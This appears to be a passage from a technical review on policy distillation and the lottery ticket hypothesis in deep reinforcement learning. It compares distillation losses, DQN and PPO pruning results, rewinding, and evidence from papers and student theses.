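The student network can be smaller than the expert, the same size or larger (*How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Rusu and colleagues mostly wanted smaller students. The lottery ticket experiments use students at least as large as the expert, so that there are spare weights to prune.

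Vischer and colleagues, who ran those experiments, call the method supervised policy distillation in their 2021 preprint and behavioural cloning in the version published at ICLR 2022. Elsewhere, behavioural cloning often means copying only the actions an expert took, since the expert may be a person whose estimates nobody can record. But the student networks in these experiments learn the expert's value for every action, or its probability of choosing each one.

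### The loss functions

Suppose a DQN expert assigns Q-values of 5.00, 5.02 and 3.00 to three actions in some state, so it picks the second. The simplest way to train a student is to minimise the squared error, which adds up the squared differences between the two sets of Q-values:

L = Σₐ (q_expert(a) − q_student(a))²

Student A outputs 5.03, 5.00 and 3.00. Its squared error is only 0.0013, but it picks the first action, while the expert picks the second. Student B outputs 4.00, 4.50 and 2.00. Its error is 2.27, over a thousand times larger, yet it picks the same action as the expert. A single mistake like Student A's does little harm, because the two actions are almost equally good. However, Rusu and colleagues note that close values are common in Atari games, where the agent makes 15 decisions a second and rewards can be rare. A student can therefore have a small squared error and still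 often choose differently from the expert.

The alternative is to compare probabilities. The softmax function turns Q-values into probabilities that add up to one:

p(a) = exp(q(a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(q(b)/τ)

The temperature τ controls how sharply the probabilities favour the best action. At τ = 1, the expert's Q-values become 46%, 47% and 6%, which hardly separates the first two actions. At τ = 0.01, they become 12%, 88% and practically zero. The student's outputs go through a softmax without any scaling, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far its probabilities s are from the expert's:

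KL = Σₐ p(a) × ln(p(a)/s(a))

If the student's probabilities are 30%, 60% and 10%, the divergence is 0.12 × ln(0.12/0.30) + 0.88 × ln(0.88/0.60), or about 0.23. If the first two are swapped, the divergence is about 0.75, so this loss does penalise a preference for the wrong action.

The cross-entropy, −Σₐ p(a) × ln s(a), is 0.59 for the first of these students. It exceeds the KL divergence by 0.37, which depends only on the expert, so the two losses change the student's weights in the same direction. No temperature is needed when the expert's network already outputs action probabilities, as it does in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an on-policy method that Vischer and colleagues used to train some of their experts.

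Rusu and colleagues also tried a third loss, negative log likelihood, which treats the expert's top action as the only correct answer and ignores the rest. They compared all three on four games, with students of the same size as the expert. The table gives each student's score as a share of the expert's:

| Game | Squared error | Top action only | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 33.9% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
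| Freeway | 99.4% | 101.4% | 103.5% |
| Pong | 94.4% | 94.9% | 100.9% |
| Q*bert | 122.2% | 147.6% | 155.0% |

The KL divergence loss performed best in every comparison, with a temperature of 0.01, the best of four values tested. Distillation for classifiers usually does the opposite, using a high temperature to soften the targets. *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025) applies the same loss to make compact controllers for mobile networks.

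Vischer and colleagues nevertheless trained the students of their DQN experts with squared error, or in the 2022 version with the similar Huber loss, which is less sensitive to large errors. This is reasonable for their purpose, because a DQN that learns from reward also learns Q-values by reducing an error of this kind, so it faces the same sort of problem as the student. But Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues (2019) warn in *Distilling Policy Distillation* that subtle variations in the method can drastically change performance, and squared error was the weakest loss in the Atari comparison. If a sparse student of a DQN does badly, the loss may be part of the reason.

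### What distillation holds fixed

A reinforcement learning agent's actions affect the data it learns from, and it has to explore. A DQN also computes its training targets partly from its own estimates, so the targets change as it learns. In distillation, the expert supplies the states, so the student doesn't need to explore. The expert also supplies the targets, and the target for a given state never changes.

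Distillation removes the difficulties of exploration, shifting data and moving targets together. If a sparse student succeeds where an equally sparse agent fails to learn from reward, any of the three could be the cause, and the comparison alone cannot show which.

Unlike an image classifier's mistakes, a student's mistakes also change the inputs it sees next. A good Cart-Pole expert rarely lets the pole tilt far, so its records may contain few examples of how to recover. A student that makes a small error can then drift into states it has never trained on and make larger errors there. One known remedy is to let the student generate some of the training data. Rusu and colleagues did not do this, but their students still did well when they started from positions that professional human players had reached. The random 5% of the expert's actions probably helped by making the recorded states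 more varied.

In distillation, the labels come from another neural network, so the size of that network is an upper limit on how large a network needs to be to reproduce them. No such limit is known in advance for photographs labelled by people. On Cart-Pole, an expert with two hidden layers of 64 neurons has 4,480 weights, and a student with two layers of 128 has 17,152. Copying the expert's weights into half of the student's hidden neurons and setting all other weights to zero would reproduce the expert exactly, at 74% sparsity. Since a sparse solution is known to exist, the experiment tests whether a sparse student can reach a good solution by training from its own initial weights.

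### Winning tickets in distilled students

Vischer and colleagues tested this on varied tasks. They designed one of them, a maze on a grid of 10 by 20 squares. The agent earns a point for each of 42 coins, loses one for each of 12 poisons it touches, and has to avoid two patrolling enemies. The input has 1,200 binary values, which mark the position of every type of object. In Acrobot, the agent has to swing a two-link pendulum above a line as quickly as possible. The MinAtar games are miniature versions of Atari games, and the PyBullet tasks involve continuous control in a physics simulator.

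| Task | Expert's hidden layers | Student's hidden layers | Loss | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid maze | 64, 32 or 128, 64 | 128, 64 or 256, 128 | Squared error | 2,000,000 |
| Cart-Pole | 64, 64 or 128, 128 | 128, 128 or 256, 256 | Cross-entropy | 10,000 |
| Acrobot | 128, 64 | 128, 64 or 256, 128 or 512, 256 | Cross-entropy | 200,000 |
| MinAtar, fully connected | 512, 256 | 1024, 512 | Squared error, later Huber | 10,000,000 |
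| MinAtar, convolutional | 16 filters, then 128, 64 | 16 filters, then 128, 64 | Squared error, later Huber | 5,000,000 |
| PyBullet | 64, 64 | 64, 64 | KL divergence | 500,000 |

The maze distillation comes from the 2021 preprint and the PyBullet tasks from the 2022 version. The Cart-Pole and Acrobot experiments were repeated 15 times and the maze and MinAtar experiments 5 times, each with a new random start.

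The search used ordinary iterative magnitude pruning at 20% per round, with the expert's outputs as the training targets. Searches of 20 to 30 rounds took between half a day and five days and left between 1.2% and 0.1% of the weights. The students were reset to their initial weights, without rewinding to weights from early in training, so their starting point meets the strict definition of a winning ticket.

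In both tasks of the original preprint, the maze and Cart-Pole, the tickets outperformed random sparse students, which fell behind at moderate sparsity. Distilled students therefore show a lottery ticket effect. Much of the tickets' advantage remained when Vischer and colleagues shuffled the remaining initial weights within each layer, so most of it seems to come from the mask.

It is harder to tell how far a student can be pruned before it performs worse than the dense one. Vischer and colleagues plot average return with a band of one standard deviation, but do not state the sparsity at which students start to degrade. They also do not set a tolerance like the 0.2 or 0.5 points used to decide whether a sparse classifier matches its dense counterpart. Where a curve starts to fall is therefore a matter of judgement, particularly if returns vary a lot between runs.

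The experiments also varied the size of the dense student. When two students had the same number of weights left, the one that had started larger performed better and had a greater advantage over a control with shuffled masks and weights. This would be expected if larger networks contain more potential tickets, but the larger students also go through more rounds of training and pruning. A Cart-Pole student with layers of 128 units reaches about 1,840 weights after 10 rounds, while one with layers of 256 units, which starts with 67,072 weights, needs 16 rounds to reach about 1,890. The larger student's better result might come from this longer search, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

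Researchers have also found tickets in image models trained by distillation. *Random Teachers are Good Teachers* (2023) trained a student, without labels, to match the outputs of a teacher with random weights, then used the student's weights as the starting point for iterative pruning on a real classification task. Sparse networks reset to these weights stayed accurate under heavy pruning, whereas networks reset to the weights from before distillation lost a lot of accuracy at every pruning level. Distillation from a random teacher seems to serve the same purpose as the first epochs of ordinary training. By the strict definition, the result is a matching subnetwork rather than a winning ticket, because its starting weights are no longer random.

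### Small students are not tickets

The small networks that policy distillation is best known for producing are not winning tickets. A small distilled student has few neurons but all the connections between them. It starts from new random weights and is not pruned from a larger student.

Rusu and colleagues trained three such students on each of ten Atari games, using the KL divergence. Their average scores, as a share of the expert's, were:

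| Network | Weights and biases | Share of the expert's size | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert (DQN) | 1,693,362 | 100% | 100% |
| Largest student | 427,874 | 25% | 108.3% |
| Middle student | 113,346 | 7% | 101.7% |
| Smallest student | 61,954 | 4% | 83.9% |

Results differed widely between games, which the averages don't show. The smallest student reached 137% of its expert's score on Seaquest but only 21% on Space Invaders, where even the largest student scored below the expert.

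These results complicate the use of distillation to test the hypothesis. Before 2018, the case for training large networks and pruning them later was that small ones train badly from scratch. But a dense student 7% of the expert's size trained very well from scratch when it had the expert's outputs to copy. A sparse student matching its dense counterpart is therefore less surprising than a sparse classifier doing so, because an ordinary small network might have matched it too. A fair test would compare the ticket with a small dense student that has the same number of weights, one of the conditions Ma and colleagues set for classifiers. Vischer and colleagues describe no small dense control. Their random sparse students are a weaker control, since random pruning at high sparsity can cut off much of a small layer.

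Rusu and colleagues speculated that a DQN needs its size for learning rather than for playing, because it has to represent a series of different policies while it learns from reward, but the student only has to represent the last one. They pointed to earlier evidence that small DQNs learn much worse from reward.

Later work made students even smaller. In *Real-time Policy Distillation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sun and Fazli (2019) trained the expert and the student at the same time, passing on the expert's latest policy as it improved. This cut distillation time by half or more, and in most games a student with as little as 1.7% of the expert's size reached the expert's level. But the student's targets changed throughout training because the expert was still learning. A ticket from such a student would isolate the effect of a learner's influence on its own data less cleanly than one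 from a student trained with a finished expert.

### Using distillation to find tickets

Distillation can also be part of the search for a ticket. In this case, the teacher is not an expert, and the sparse network may have nothing to do with reinforcement learning. One example is Concrete Ticket Search, the December 2025 method that replaces repeated pruning with a single search. In *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, Arora and Teuscher apply it to image classifiers.

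They train ResNet-20 for 7.5 of 160 epochs before freezing its weights. At a target sparsity of 99.3%, each connection starts with a 0.7% probability of staying in the network, and the search raises some probabilities and lowers others.

The obstacle is that a connection is either present or absent, and gradient descent cannot adjust a choice between zero and one by small steps. The method therefore uses a soft mask, whose entries lie between zero and one:

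s = σ((logit(α) + ε) / τ)

Here α is the connection's probability, logit(α) is ln(α/(1 − α)), ε is random noise, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from zero to one. The temperature τ is two thirds. For a connection with α = 0.5, the logit is zero, so noise of +1 gives a mask entry s of 0.82 and noise of −1 gives 0.18. The connection is mostly on or mostly off, but a small change in α still causes a small change in s, as gradient descent requires.

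The search minimises a loss with two terms. The first measures how poorly the sparse network performs, and the second grows as the expected number of connections exceeds the target. At every step, the method rescales the second term so that its gradient with respect to the probabilities is about as large as the first term's. It drops the second term once the network is sparse enough. After the search, the connections with the highest probabilities form the mask, and the sparse network trains for the rest of the schedule, starting from the frozen weights.

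The first part uses distillation. The best version treats the dense network as the teacher and penalises the sparse network for producing different class probabilities. This teacher has had only 7.5 epochs of training, so it is far from an expert. The aim is for the sparse network to behave as the dense network does at that point, in the hope that it will then train in a similar way.

The loss is a KL divergence, but with the two networks in the opposite order from policy distillation. It weights each term by the student's probabilities, so it strongly penalises a student for giving probability to an answer that the teacher rules out. In the earlier example with three actions, the student with probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10% had a divergence of 0.23. The reversed divergence would be about 20, almost all of it from the 10% on the action that the expert practically never takes.

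On ResNet-20 and CIFAR-10, the search with this loss compares with iterative pruning and rewinding as follows:

| Sparsity | Concrete Ticket Search | Time | Rewinding | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98.2% | 81.7% | 7.9 minutes | 83.5% | 78.7 minutes |
| 99.3% | 74.0% | 7.9 minutes | 68.3% | 95.2 minutes |
| 99.7% | 58.8% | 7.9 minutes | 55.7% | 108.3 minutes |

The times include finding the ticket and training it. Each training run takes roughly four minutes. Rewinding needs more rounds as sparsity increases, while the new method always takes about as long as two runs. A faster version that searches for only 20 epochs reached 79.0% accuracy at 98.6% sparsity, about one percentage point below the full search. All of these tickets remain far less accurate than the dense network, and at 98.2% sparsity rewinding still does better.

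It is not clear how much of this success is due to distillation. Arora and Teuscher tried six objectives for the search, and two that used the ordinary classification loss also did well. Two others, which matched the sparse network's internal activations or gradients to those of the dense network, did poorly. Running a single search over all connections at once may matter more than the exact loss. They tested the method only on image classifiers, so it is not known whether it would find tickets in a student that copies an expert's policy.

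Dataset distillation condenses a training set into a much smaller set of examples, and unlike policy distillation it has no student copying a teacher's outputs. McDermott and Parhi (2025), in *Finding Stable Subnetworks at Initialization with Dataset Distillation*, used such condensed data for the training runs inside iterative pruning. With 150 times fewer training examples, their subnetworks, which started from the initial weights, matched the performance of rewinding on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. Some of these subnetworks were stable to SGD noise even though the dense network was not, so an unstable dense network does not rule out a trainable ticket at initialisation.

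## Winning tickets in off-policy reinforcement learning

Unlike a distilled student, which trains on answers an expert has already worked out, an off-policy agent has to work out its own answers from rewards, and those answers change while it learns. The main test of whether winning tickets still exist under these conditions is a set of DQN experiments by Vischer and colleagues. An earlier study by Yu and colleagues is only partly relevant because it used a different kind of agent, and a few student theses add smaller tests.

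### How a deep Q-network learns

A DQN learns a Q-value for each action, which is its estimate of the future reward from taking that action. A discount factor γ, usually just below one, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37.

The agent could wait until the end of each game and compare its estimate with the return it actually got. Temporal-difference learning doesn't wait. After a single step from state s with action a, the agent knows the reward r and the next state s′, and it already has estimates for s′. It combines them into a target:

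y = r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

It then trains the network to move its old estimate towards y by minimising the temporal-difference loss, averaged over a batch of steps:

L(θ) = (y − Q(s, a; θ))²

If the game ended on that step, y is r. Otherwise y is a bootstrapped target, meaning that it comes partly from the agent's own estimates. It should still be slightly better than the old estimate because it includes one real reward.

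DQN computes its training targets from its own value estimates, which makes learning unstable, and there are two standard remedies. The first is a target network, a copy of the network whose weights θ⁻ are refreshed only occasionally. The agent computes targets with this copy, so they don't shift after every update. The second is a replay buffer, which stores past steps as (s, a, r, s′) and supplies random batches of them for training. Consecutive steps of a game are very similar, and random sampling makes the steps in each batch more varied. In the maze experiments of Vischer and colleagues, the buffer held the latest 100,000 steps of a 5-million-step training run. On Cart-Pole, it held 20,000 of 80,000 steps, a quarter of the run.

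To explore, the agent follows an epsilon-greedy rule. It picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimated value. In the maze, which has four possible moves, ε = 0.1 gives the move with the highest estimate a probability of 92.5% and the other three 2.5% each. The maze agents began with ε = 1, choosing every action at random, and lowered it to 0.01 over the first million steps.

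DQN is off-policy in two ways. Its replay buffer contains steps that older, worse versions of the agent took. Its learning target also assumes that the agent will next take the action with the highest estimated value, even if it actually took a random one.

### One target, worked out

Suppose the maze agent moves right, picks up a coin (r = 1), and lands in a new square. The two networks value the four possible next moves as follows:

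| Next move | Current network | Target network |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| Down | 9.0 | 8.6 |
| Left | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| Right | 8.5 | 9.4 |

With γ = 0.99, the ordinary DQN target is 1 + 0.99 × 9.4 = 10.306. If the network's old estimate for the coin move was 9.2, the error is 1.106, and training raises the estimate.

Taking the maximum over noisy estimates tends to inflate the target. If all four next moves were really worth 8.5, the highest of the four estimates would tend to come out above 8.5, and the agent would train on that inflated number. Double Q-learning, which Vischer and colleagues used, has the current network choose the move (down, at 9.0) and the target network supply its value (8.6). The target becomes 1 + 0.99 × 8.6 = 9.514, and the error falls to 0.314. A move now inflates the target only if the current network ranks it highest and the target network also overestimates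 it.

The agents also used prioritised replay, which draws steps with large errors more often. The chance of drawing a step is proportional to its error raised to a power, set here to 0.6, so a step with an error of 1.106 comes up about 2.1 times as often as one with an error of 0.314. A second setting corrects for this bias by shrinking the updates from over-drawn steps, and the correction reaches full strength by the end of training.

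Now suppose the agent improves and refreshes its target network, which then gives the move down a value of 9.2 instead of 8.6. The target for the same stored step, with the same coin, rises from 9.514 to 10.108.

### Why DQN or PPO might be harder to prune

Vischer and colleagues compared DQN with PPO, their on-policy method. PPO trains a policy network, which gives a probability for each action, and a value network, which estimates how good the current state is. The agent collects data with its current policy, trains on it for a few passes and then discards it. To keep the policy from changing abruptly, PPO limits how much training rewards a change in an action's probability. If the probability rises from 0.40 to 0.50, the ratio of new to old is 1.25, but with the Cart-Pole limit of 0.2, there is no added reward for raising the ratio above 1.2.

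Vischer and colleagues expected PPO to tolerate less pruning than DQN, and with good reason. PPO explores by sampling actions from the network's own probabilities, so damage to the network also damages exploration, whereas a DQN's random moves don't depend on the network.

One can argue the reverse just as easily. The target network is a copy of the current network, so in a pruned DQN it has the same mask. A sparse DQN therefore computes its own training targets with a sparse network, and its errors can feed back into what it learns next. PPO's value network can have a similar problem, but PPO doesn't use it to choose actions. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis and value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis by Debes (2022), also cites a 2020 finding by Kumar and colleagues that value-based agents tend to end up with networks that behave like smaller ones. If so, a DQN has less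 spare capacity than its size suggests.

Debes cautions that the networks people normally use for both kinds of agent may be less oversized than image classifiers, and so have less to prune. Earlier studies found that layers of up to 2,048 units can improve these agents.

### The first test: agents trained with slightly old data

In 2019, Yu and colleagues ran the first search for winning tickets in reinforcement learning agents. They used nine Atari games and three control tasks: Cart-Pole, Acrobot and LunarLander (landing a small spacecraft). The control agents had three fully connected hidden layers of 128 or 256 units. The Atari agents had four convolutional layers followed by two hidden layers of 512 units, and used the same training settings for all nine games.

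Yu and colleagues ran each search for 20 rounds. Each round pruned 20% of the remaining parameters globally, including biases, which left about 1.2% at the end. They repeated the search three times per game. They scored a ticket by its average reward at the end of training, over the last 100 episodes on the control tasks and the last 1,024 on Atari. They compared it with a random sparse network of the same size and explicitly did not require it to match the dense network.

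Tickets beat random networks on all three control tasks, but the Atari results varied much more. Tickets had a clear advantage on Assault, Seaquest and Berzerk and a slight one on Breakout and Centipede. Pruning to a ticket raised the reward on Berzerk and Q*bert. Tickets had no advantage on Krull, because random networks also did well at the most extreme sparsity. Yu and colleagues suspect that the network is so oversized for Krull that 20 rounds of pruning never reached the point where the choice of connections matters. Debes concludes from the same curves that tickets did not do significantly better than random networks on four of the nine games.

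Kangaroo is the oddest case because the dense agent failed to learn the game with the shared settings. The tickets outperformed it by learning a little, but they still scored far below a good level.

Yu and colleagues described their Atari training as "asynchronous and off-policy", although the agents used advantage actor-critic (A2C), which trains a policy and a value network together and is on-policy by design. The trainer drew its batches from a common pool fed by 1,024 games running in parallel, so the policy had often changed by the time the trainer used a step. To correct for this, they used an importance ratio, the probability of the action under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that took it. If an action's probability has fallen from 0.4 to 0.2, the step counts half. If it has risen from 0.3 to 0.6, the ratio is 2, but they capped it at 1.5 to keep training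 stable.

The Atari agents therefore learned from data gathered by earlier policies, which is the usual definition of off-policy learning. But the lag was short, and the correction was meant to make the data look on-policy again. The agents had no long-lived replay buffer, took no maximum over their own estimates, and explored by sampling from the policy. Vischer and colleagues and Debes both classify the study as on-policy. It is fair evidence that tickets can survive slightly old data, but it doesn't test training towards the maximum of the network's own estimates, which looks like the most dangerous feature of DQN for a sparse network.

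### DQN tickets by task

Vischer and colleagues searched for winning tickets in DQN agents on the grid maze, Cart-Pole and four MinAtar games. The comparison with PPO comes from their 2021 preprint. They repeated each task as many times as in the distillation experiments. They also kept the best version of each agent rather than the last, which removed some of the noise from unstable training.

Tickets beat random sparse networks for both DQN and PPO. How far pruning could go depended on the task:

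| Task | Agent | Effect of pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | PPO | Strong performance at high sparsity |
| Cart-Pole | DQN | Decline from moderate sparsity |
| Grid maze | PPO | Decline at lower sparsity than DQN |
| Grid maze | DQN | Strong performance at higher sparsity than PPO |
| MinAtar Freeway | DQN | Good performance even at high sparsity |
| MinAtar Breakout, Space Invaders | DQN | Steady decline as sparsity rises |
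| MinAtar Asterix | DQN | Improvement at moderate sparsity, but only without convolutional layers |

They present these results as curves and don't quantify "moderate". Still, the Cart-Pole and maze results together refute both the simple prediction that PPO must be harder to prune because its network controls exploration and the prediction that DQN must be harder.

Their explanation is that each method does best on the kind of problem it was built for, which is visual tasks for DQN and control with few inputs for PPO. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only two tasks, and the maze is only loosely visual because its inputs are binary.

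Training time is another possible explanation. Each Cart-Pole agent trained for 80,000 steps at every sparsity, but Debes found that sparse agents tend to take longer than dense ones to reach the same reward, so much so that the last pruning rounds took far more computing time than the first. With a fixed number of steps, pruning can therefore seem to have ruined an agent that is only learning more slowly. A slow ticket does fail the original hypothesis, which requires commensurate training time. But if 80,000 steps were barely enough for DQN and plenty for PPO, the Cart-Pole result would appear even if both methods needed the same number of weights.

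The Atari experiments of Yu and colleagues give some support to the MinAtar ranking. Breakout and Space Invaders were also the games where random pruning hurt performance almost immediately. Yu and colleagues trained different agents with a different method on the full versions of the games, so the similarity probably comes from the games themselves.

The version of the study published in 2022 also covers full Atari games, but with PPO agents, so it adds no evidence about DQN on those games. The training runs were also short, at 2.5 million environment steps each. Debes notes that agents commonly need millions or tens of millions of samples to learn a single Atari game. Even with such short runs, a search of 20 rounds plus a final run takes 52.5 million steps, which explains why nobody in this literature pruned agents that had trained for as long as Atari agents usually do.

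### Whether rewinding helps agents

Large image classifiers usually need rewinding before their tickets match the dense network. For agents, the two main studies disagree.

By default, Yu and colleagues rewound the weights to the end of the first epoch, which is 5% of the way through training on the control tasks and 4% on Atari. They also tested tickets without rewinding on the three control tasks and on Assault, Breakout and Seaquest. Rewinding improved the tickets, though by very different amounts from game to game. Removing iterative pruning also made the tickets worse, and Debes reads the results as showing that one-shot pruning failed to find winning tickets on two of the three control tasks.

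Vischer and colleagues reset their agents to the initial weights. They also tried rewinding to 100,000, 400,000 and 4 million environment steps, and reported that rewinding was not necessary. These points would come 2%, 8% and 80% of the way through a maze agent's training. At 100,000 steps, a maze agent whose ε falls steadily still makes about 90% of its moves at random, so its weights hold little skill to preserve.

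Debes agrees with neither, concluding that rewinding "helps at best, never harms". The study rewound Double DQN agents and agents trained with soft actor-critic, another off-policy method, by 5% on control tasks and 1% on MinAtar. Where rewinding helped, winning tickets could be found at higher sparsity.

Network size might explain part of the disagreement. The small digit classifier LeNet was stable from the start and needed no rewinding, while deeper classifiers needed it. Vischer and colleagues used agents with about two hidden layers, and the Atari agents of Yu and colleagues were several layers deeper. But Debes also used shallow networks and saw gains on some tasks, so depth cannot be the only cause. Nobody has run the same agents on the same tasks with both procedures, so the effects of the learning method, the network and the task cannot yet be separated.

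Rewinding also complicates the comparison with random networks. The tickets that Yu and colleagues rewound started with weights from one epoch of the dense agent's training, while the random sparse networks started with new weights. This head start may explain some of the gap between them. The results of Vischer and colleagues avoid this problem because their tickets start from the original random weights.

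### Larger starting networks

If a large network succeeds because it contains more lottery tickets, a larger starting network should give a better ticket. Vischer and colleagues tested this by pruning agents of different initial sizes and comparing them at the same number of remaining weights. This is fairer than comparing at the same sparsity, because 90% sparsity leaves a large network with many more weights than a small one.

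For both PPO and DQN agents, larger starting networks did not give better tickets, and smaller networks could be pruned to fewer remaining weights before performance fell. One sentence in the 2021 preprint states that larger networks allow sparser tickets, but this appears to be a mistake, since it contradicts the preprint's list of findings and the captions of the relevant plots. The preprint also reports no benefit from larger networks for distilled students, whereas other distillation experiments found one, so the effect of size on distilled students remains unsettled.

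Vischer and colleagues suspect that the pruning method causes this result. Common schemes for drawing initial weights give smaller values to layers with many inputs, and global magnitude pruning then removes those layers' weights first, whether or not they are useful. A larger network might contain better tickets that this procedure discards, so the result doesn't refute the conjecture that large networks hold more winning tickets. It does remove a practical reason for starting large, because a bigger dense agent takes more computation to train and needs more rounds of pruning to reach the same final size.

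### Evidence from student theses

Four theses test whether value-based agents contain winning tickets. Each is weaker evidence than a published study, and most use very small networks on two easy tasks. They are still useful because they repeat the DQN experiment with different code, and one got a different result.

The most systematic study is Kosters's bachelor's thesis, *On the presence of Winning Tickets in Reinforcement Learning*. It covers DQN, double DQN and deep quality-value learning (DQV), which trains a separate network to estimate the value of a state and uses that estimate in the target. Kosters combined each algorithm with three pruning methods on Cart-Pole and Acrobot, for a total of 18 experiments, each repeated 20 times. The networks had one hidden layer of 128 units, which gives 768 weights for Cart-Pole.

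Kosters set a threshold in advance, 10 points below the dense agent's score on Cart-Pole and 25 points below it on Acrobot, and recorded how many weights remained when each network first scored below that threshold. This tests each network against the dense agent as well as against chance, and fewer remaining weights is better.

| Task | Tickets fall below the threshold with | Random sparse networks fall below it with |
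|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 5.5% to 10.7% of weights left | 21.0% to 26.2% |
| Acrobot | 10.7% to 21.0% | 26.2% to 41.0% |

The winning tickets withstood more pruning than the random networks in all 18 experiments, though some of the margins were small. In two of the Acrobot experiments, the ticket failed with 21.0% of its weights remaining and the random network with 26.2%, a difference of one round of pruning. The margins were wider on Cart-Pole, where a DQN fell below the threshold only when about 82 of its 768 weights remained.

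Debes ran larger experiments, on eight control tasks and four MinAtar games, with 31 rounds of pruning that left 0.1% of the weights. Soft actor-critic, the second algorithm in the thesis, trains a policy network alongside two Q-networks and uses the lower of the two Q-estimates to avoid inflated targets. It rewards the policy for staying somewhat random, so it needs no ε. Debes pruned all three networks together at the same rate. For every combination of algorithm and task, tickets beat random networks at one or more sparsity levels.

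On some tasks the tickets also learned faster than the dense agent. Debes measured this by the average reward over all of training, so an agent that improves early scores higher. Tickets scored up to 10–15% higher than the dense agent on MinAtar Breakout, almost 30% higher on a simulated walking ant, and up to 100% higher on Asterix. The dense agent never reached the maximum reward on these tasks, so part of the gain may be due to the dense agent having had too little training. Ma and colleagues raised the same objection about classifiers.

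Debes also tested the worry that value-based networks lose capacity, using a layer's effective rank, which measures how many independent directions its outputs use across many states. Debes defined it as the smallest number of directions that accounts for 99% of the total. On the control tasks and on MinAtar with convolutional layers, tickets generally kept their rank to higher sparsity than random networks did. On MinAtar with fully connected layers, however, the random networks had higher rank but worse scores, so a collapse in rank can't be the general reason that random sparse agents fail.

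Bornemann's *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, another bachelor's thesis, found the opposite. Its DQN tickets were not significantly better than random sparse networks on Cart-Pole (p = 0.66) or Acrobot (p = 0.87). Tickets did beat random sparse networks on Cart-Pole with deep SARSA (p = 0.02), a variant whose target uses the action the agent actually took next instead of the one with the highest estimated value. Since SARSA is on-policy, off-policy learning might be what removes the tickets' advantage.

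Kosters's positive result for DQN deserves more trust than Bornemann's result. Bornemann ran each experiment only 5 times and trained each agent for 5,000 steps, which is as few as 25 full games of Cart-Pole. According to the pseudocode, the search prunes the same trained network afresh for every sparsity level, so it is one-shot pruning. It also saves the "original" weights only after the first training run, so the tickets may not have started from random weights. The contrast between on-policy and off-policy learning is weak because the SARSA agent also trained from a replay buffer, which was large enough to hold every step it took, so its data were as old as the DQN's. Kosters found clear DQN tickets on the same two tasks, using Cart-Pole networks of almost the same size (768 weights against Bornemann's 720), four times as many repeats and iterative pruning.

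Dimofte's bachelor's thesis, *On the existence of Early-Bird tickets in Reinforcement Learning*, examined how soon the set of important weights in a DQN stabilizes. Dimofte trained agents for 500 episodes, computed a mask of the largest weights every two episodes, and measured how much the masks agreed. On Cart-Pole, masks from roughly episodes 10 to 90 resembled one another but differed from later ones, most visibly at 60% and 80% sparsity. The exploration rate ε was falling during this period, so the weights that are large while the agent explores may differ from those that are large once it plays well. The raw agreement figures overstate how similar the masks are, because two unrelated masks at 80% sparsity already agree on 68% of connections, mostly ones that both remove.

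Dimofte then applied the early masks to the initial weights and retrained. On Cart-Pole, masks from about episodes 25 to 100 produced agents that matched the dense agent at every sparsity tested, from 20% to 80%. On Acrobot, this worked only at 20%. The Cart-Pole result is mild evidence against the worry that exploration and skilled play need different weights, since networks with masks from the exploration period trained well. But Cart-Pole may be too easy to show the problem.

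### Later work

Research on tickets in off-policy agents seems to have slowed after 2022. The 2024 survey by Liu and colleagues bases its section on reinforcement learning on Yu and colleagues and Vischer and colleagues. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) cites the same two, plus a 2022 study by Graesser and colleagues that is mostly about other ways of making agents sparse. The 2026 paper's own experiments use language models that learn from automatically checkable rewards. It reports that a pretrained model contains many sparse subnetworks that work, and that choosing parameters at random reliably finds one if enough parameters are kept. The original hypothesis is about networks with random starting weights, which are very different from pretrained models, so this result doesn't help to settle the question for DQN.

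*Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the idea to teams of agents. These agents often share one network to save computation, but then they tend to behave alike. According to the "lottery group ticket" conjecture, a large enough random network contains a group of subnetworks, one mask per agent, that lets the agents behave differently while earning at least as much reward as they would with plain sharing. The formal condition applies the masks to the shared weights at the end of training. It does not require any subnetwork to train alone from its initial weights, so a group ticket could exist where no winning ticket does.

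Interest has moved towards sparse agents that are not winning tickets. *On the Interplay Between Sparsity and Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes sparse networks as less studied in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning. But *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites agents that improved on Atari after gradual pruning to 90–95% sparsity, and others that beat dense networks after random pruning before training. Results like these make a random sparse network a much harder control to beat than it seemed in 2019.

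## Whether reinforcement learning needs larger tickets than distillation

Vischer and colleagues have published two different answers to this question. In a 2021 workshop paper, they concluded that networks trained by distillation and by reinforcement learning "can be pruned to the same level of sparsity". In the version published at the ICLR conference a year later under the same title, they concluded that the distilled students tolerate more pruning, and inferred that agents learning from reward "require more degrees of freedom".

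The comparison also became more prominent. The announcement of the workshop talk, *Lottery Tickets in DRL @NERL ICLR Workshop* (2021), covers the findings on masks and inputs but not this one. In 2022 the paper lists it as its second contribution. The 2024 survey by Liu and colleagues repeats the newer conclusion without mentioning the older one or which learning algorithm the evidence came from.

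### What changed between the versions

| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Same sparsity for both | Students tolerate more pruning |
| Main tasks compared | Grid maze, Cart-Pole | Cart-Pole, Acrobot, four PyBullet tasks |
| Reinforcement learning method | DQN on the maze, PPO on Cart-Pole | PPO |
| Student's loss | Squared error on the maze, cross-entropy on Cart-Pole | Cross-entropy, or KL divergence on PyBullet |
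| Score | Best version of the agent during training | Best version of the agent during training |

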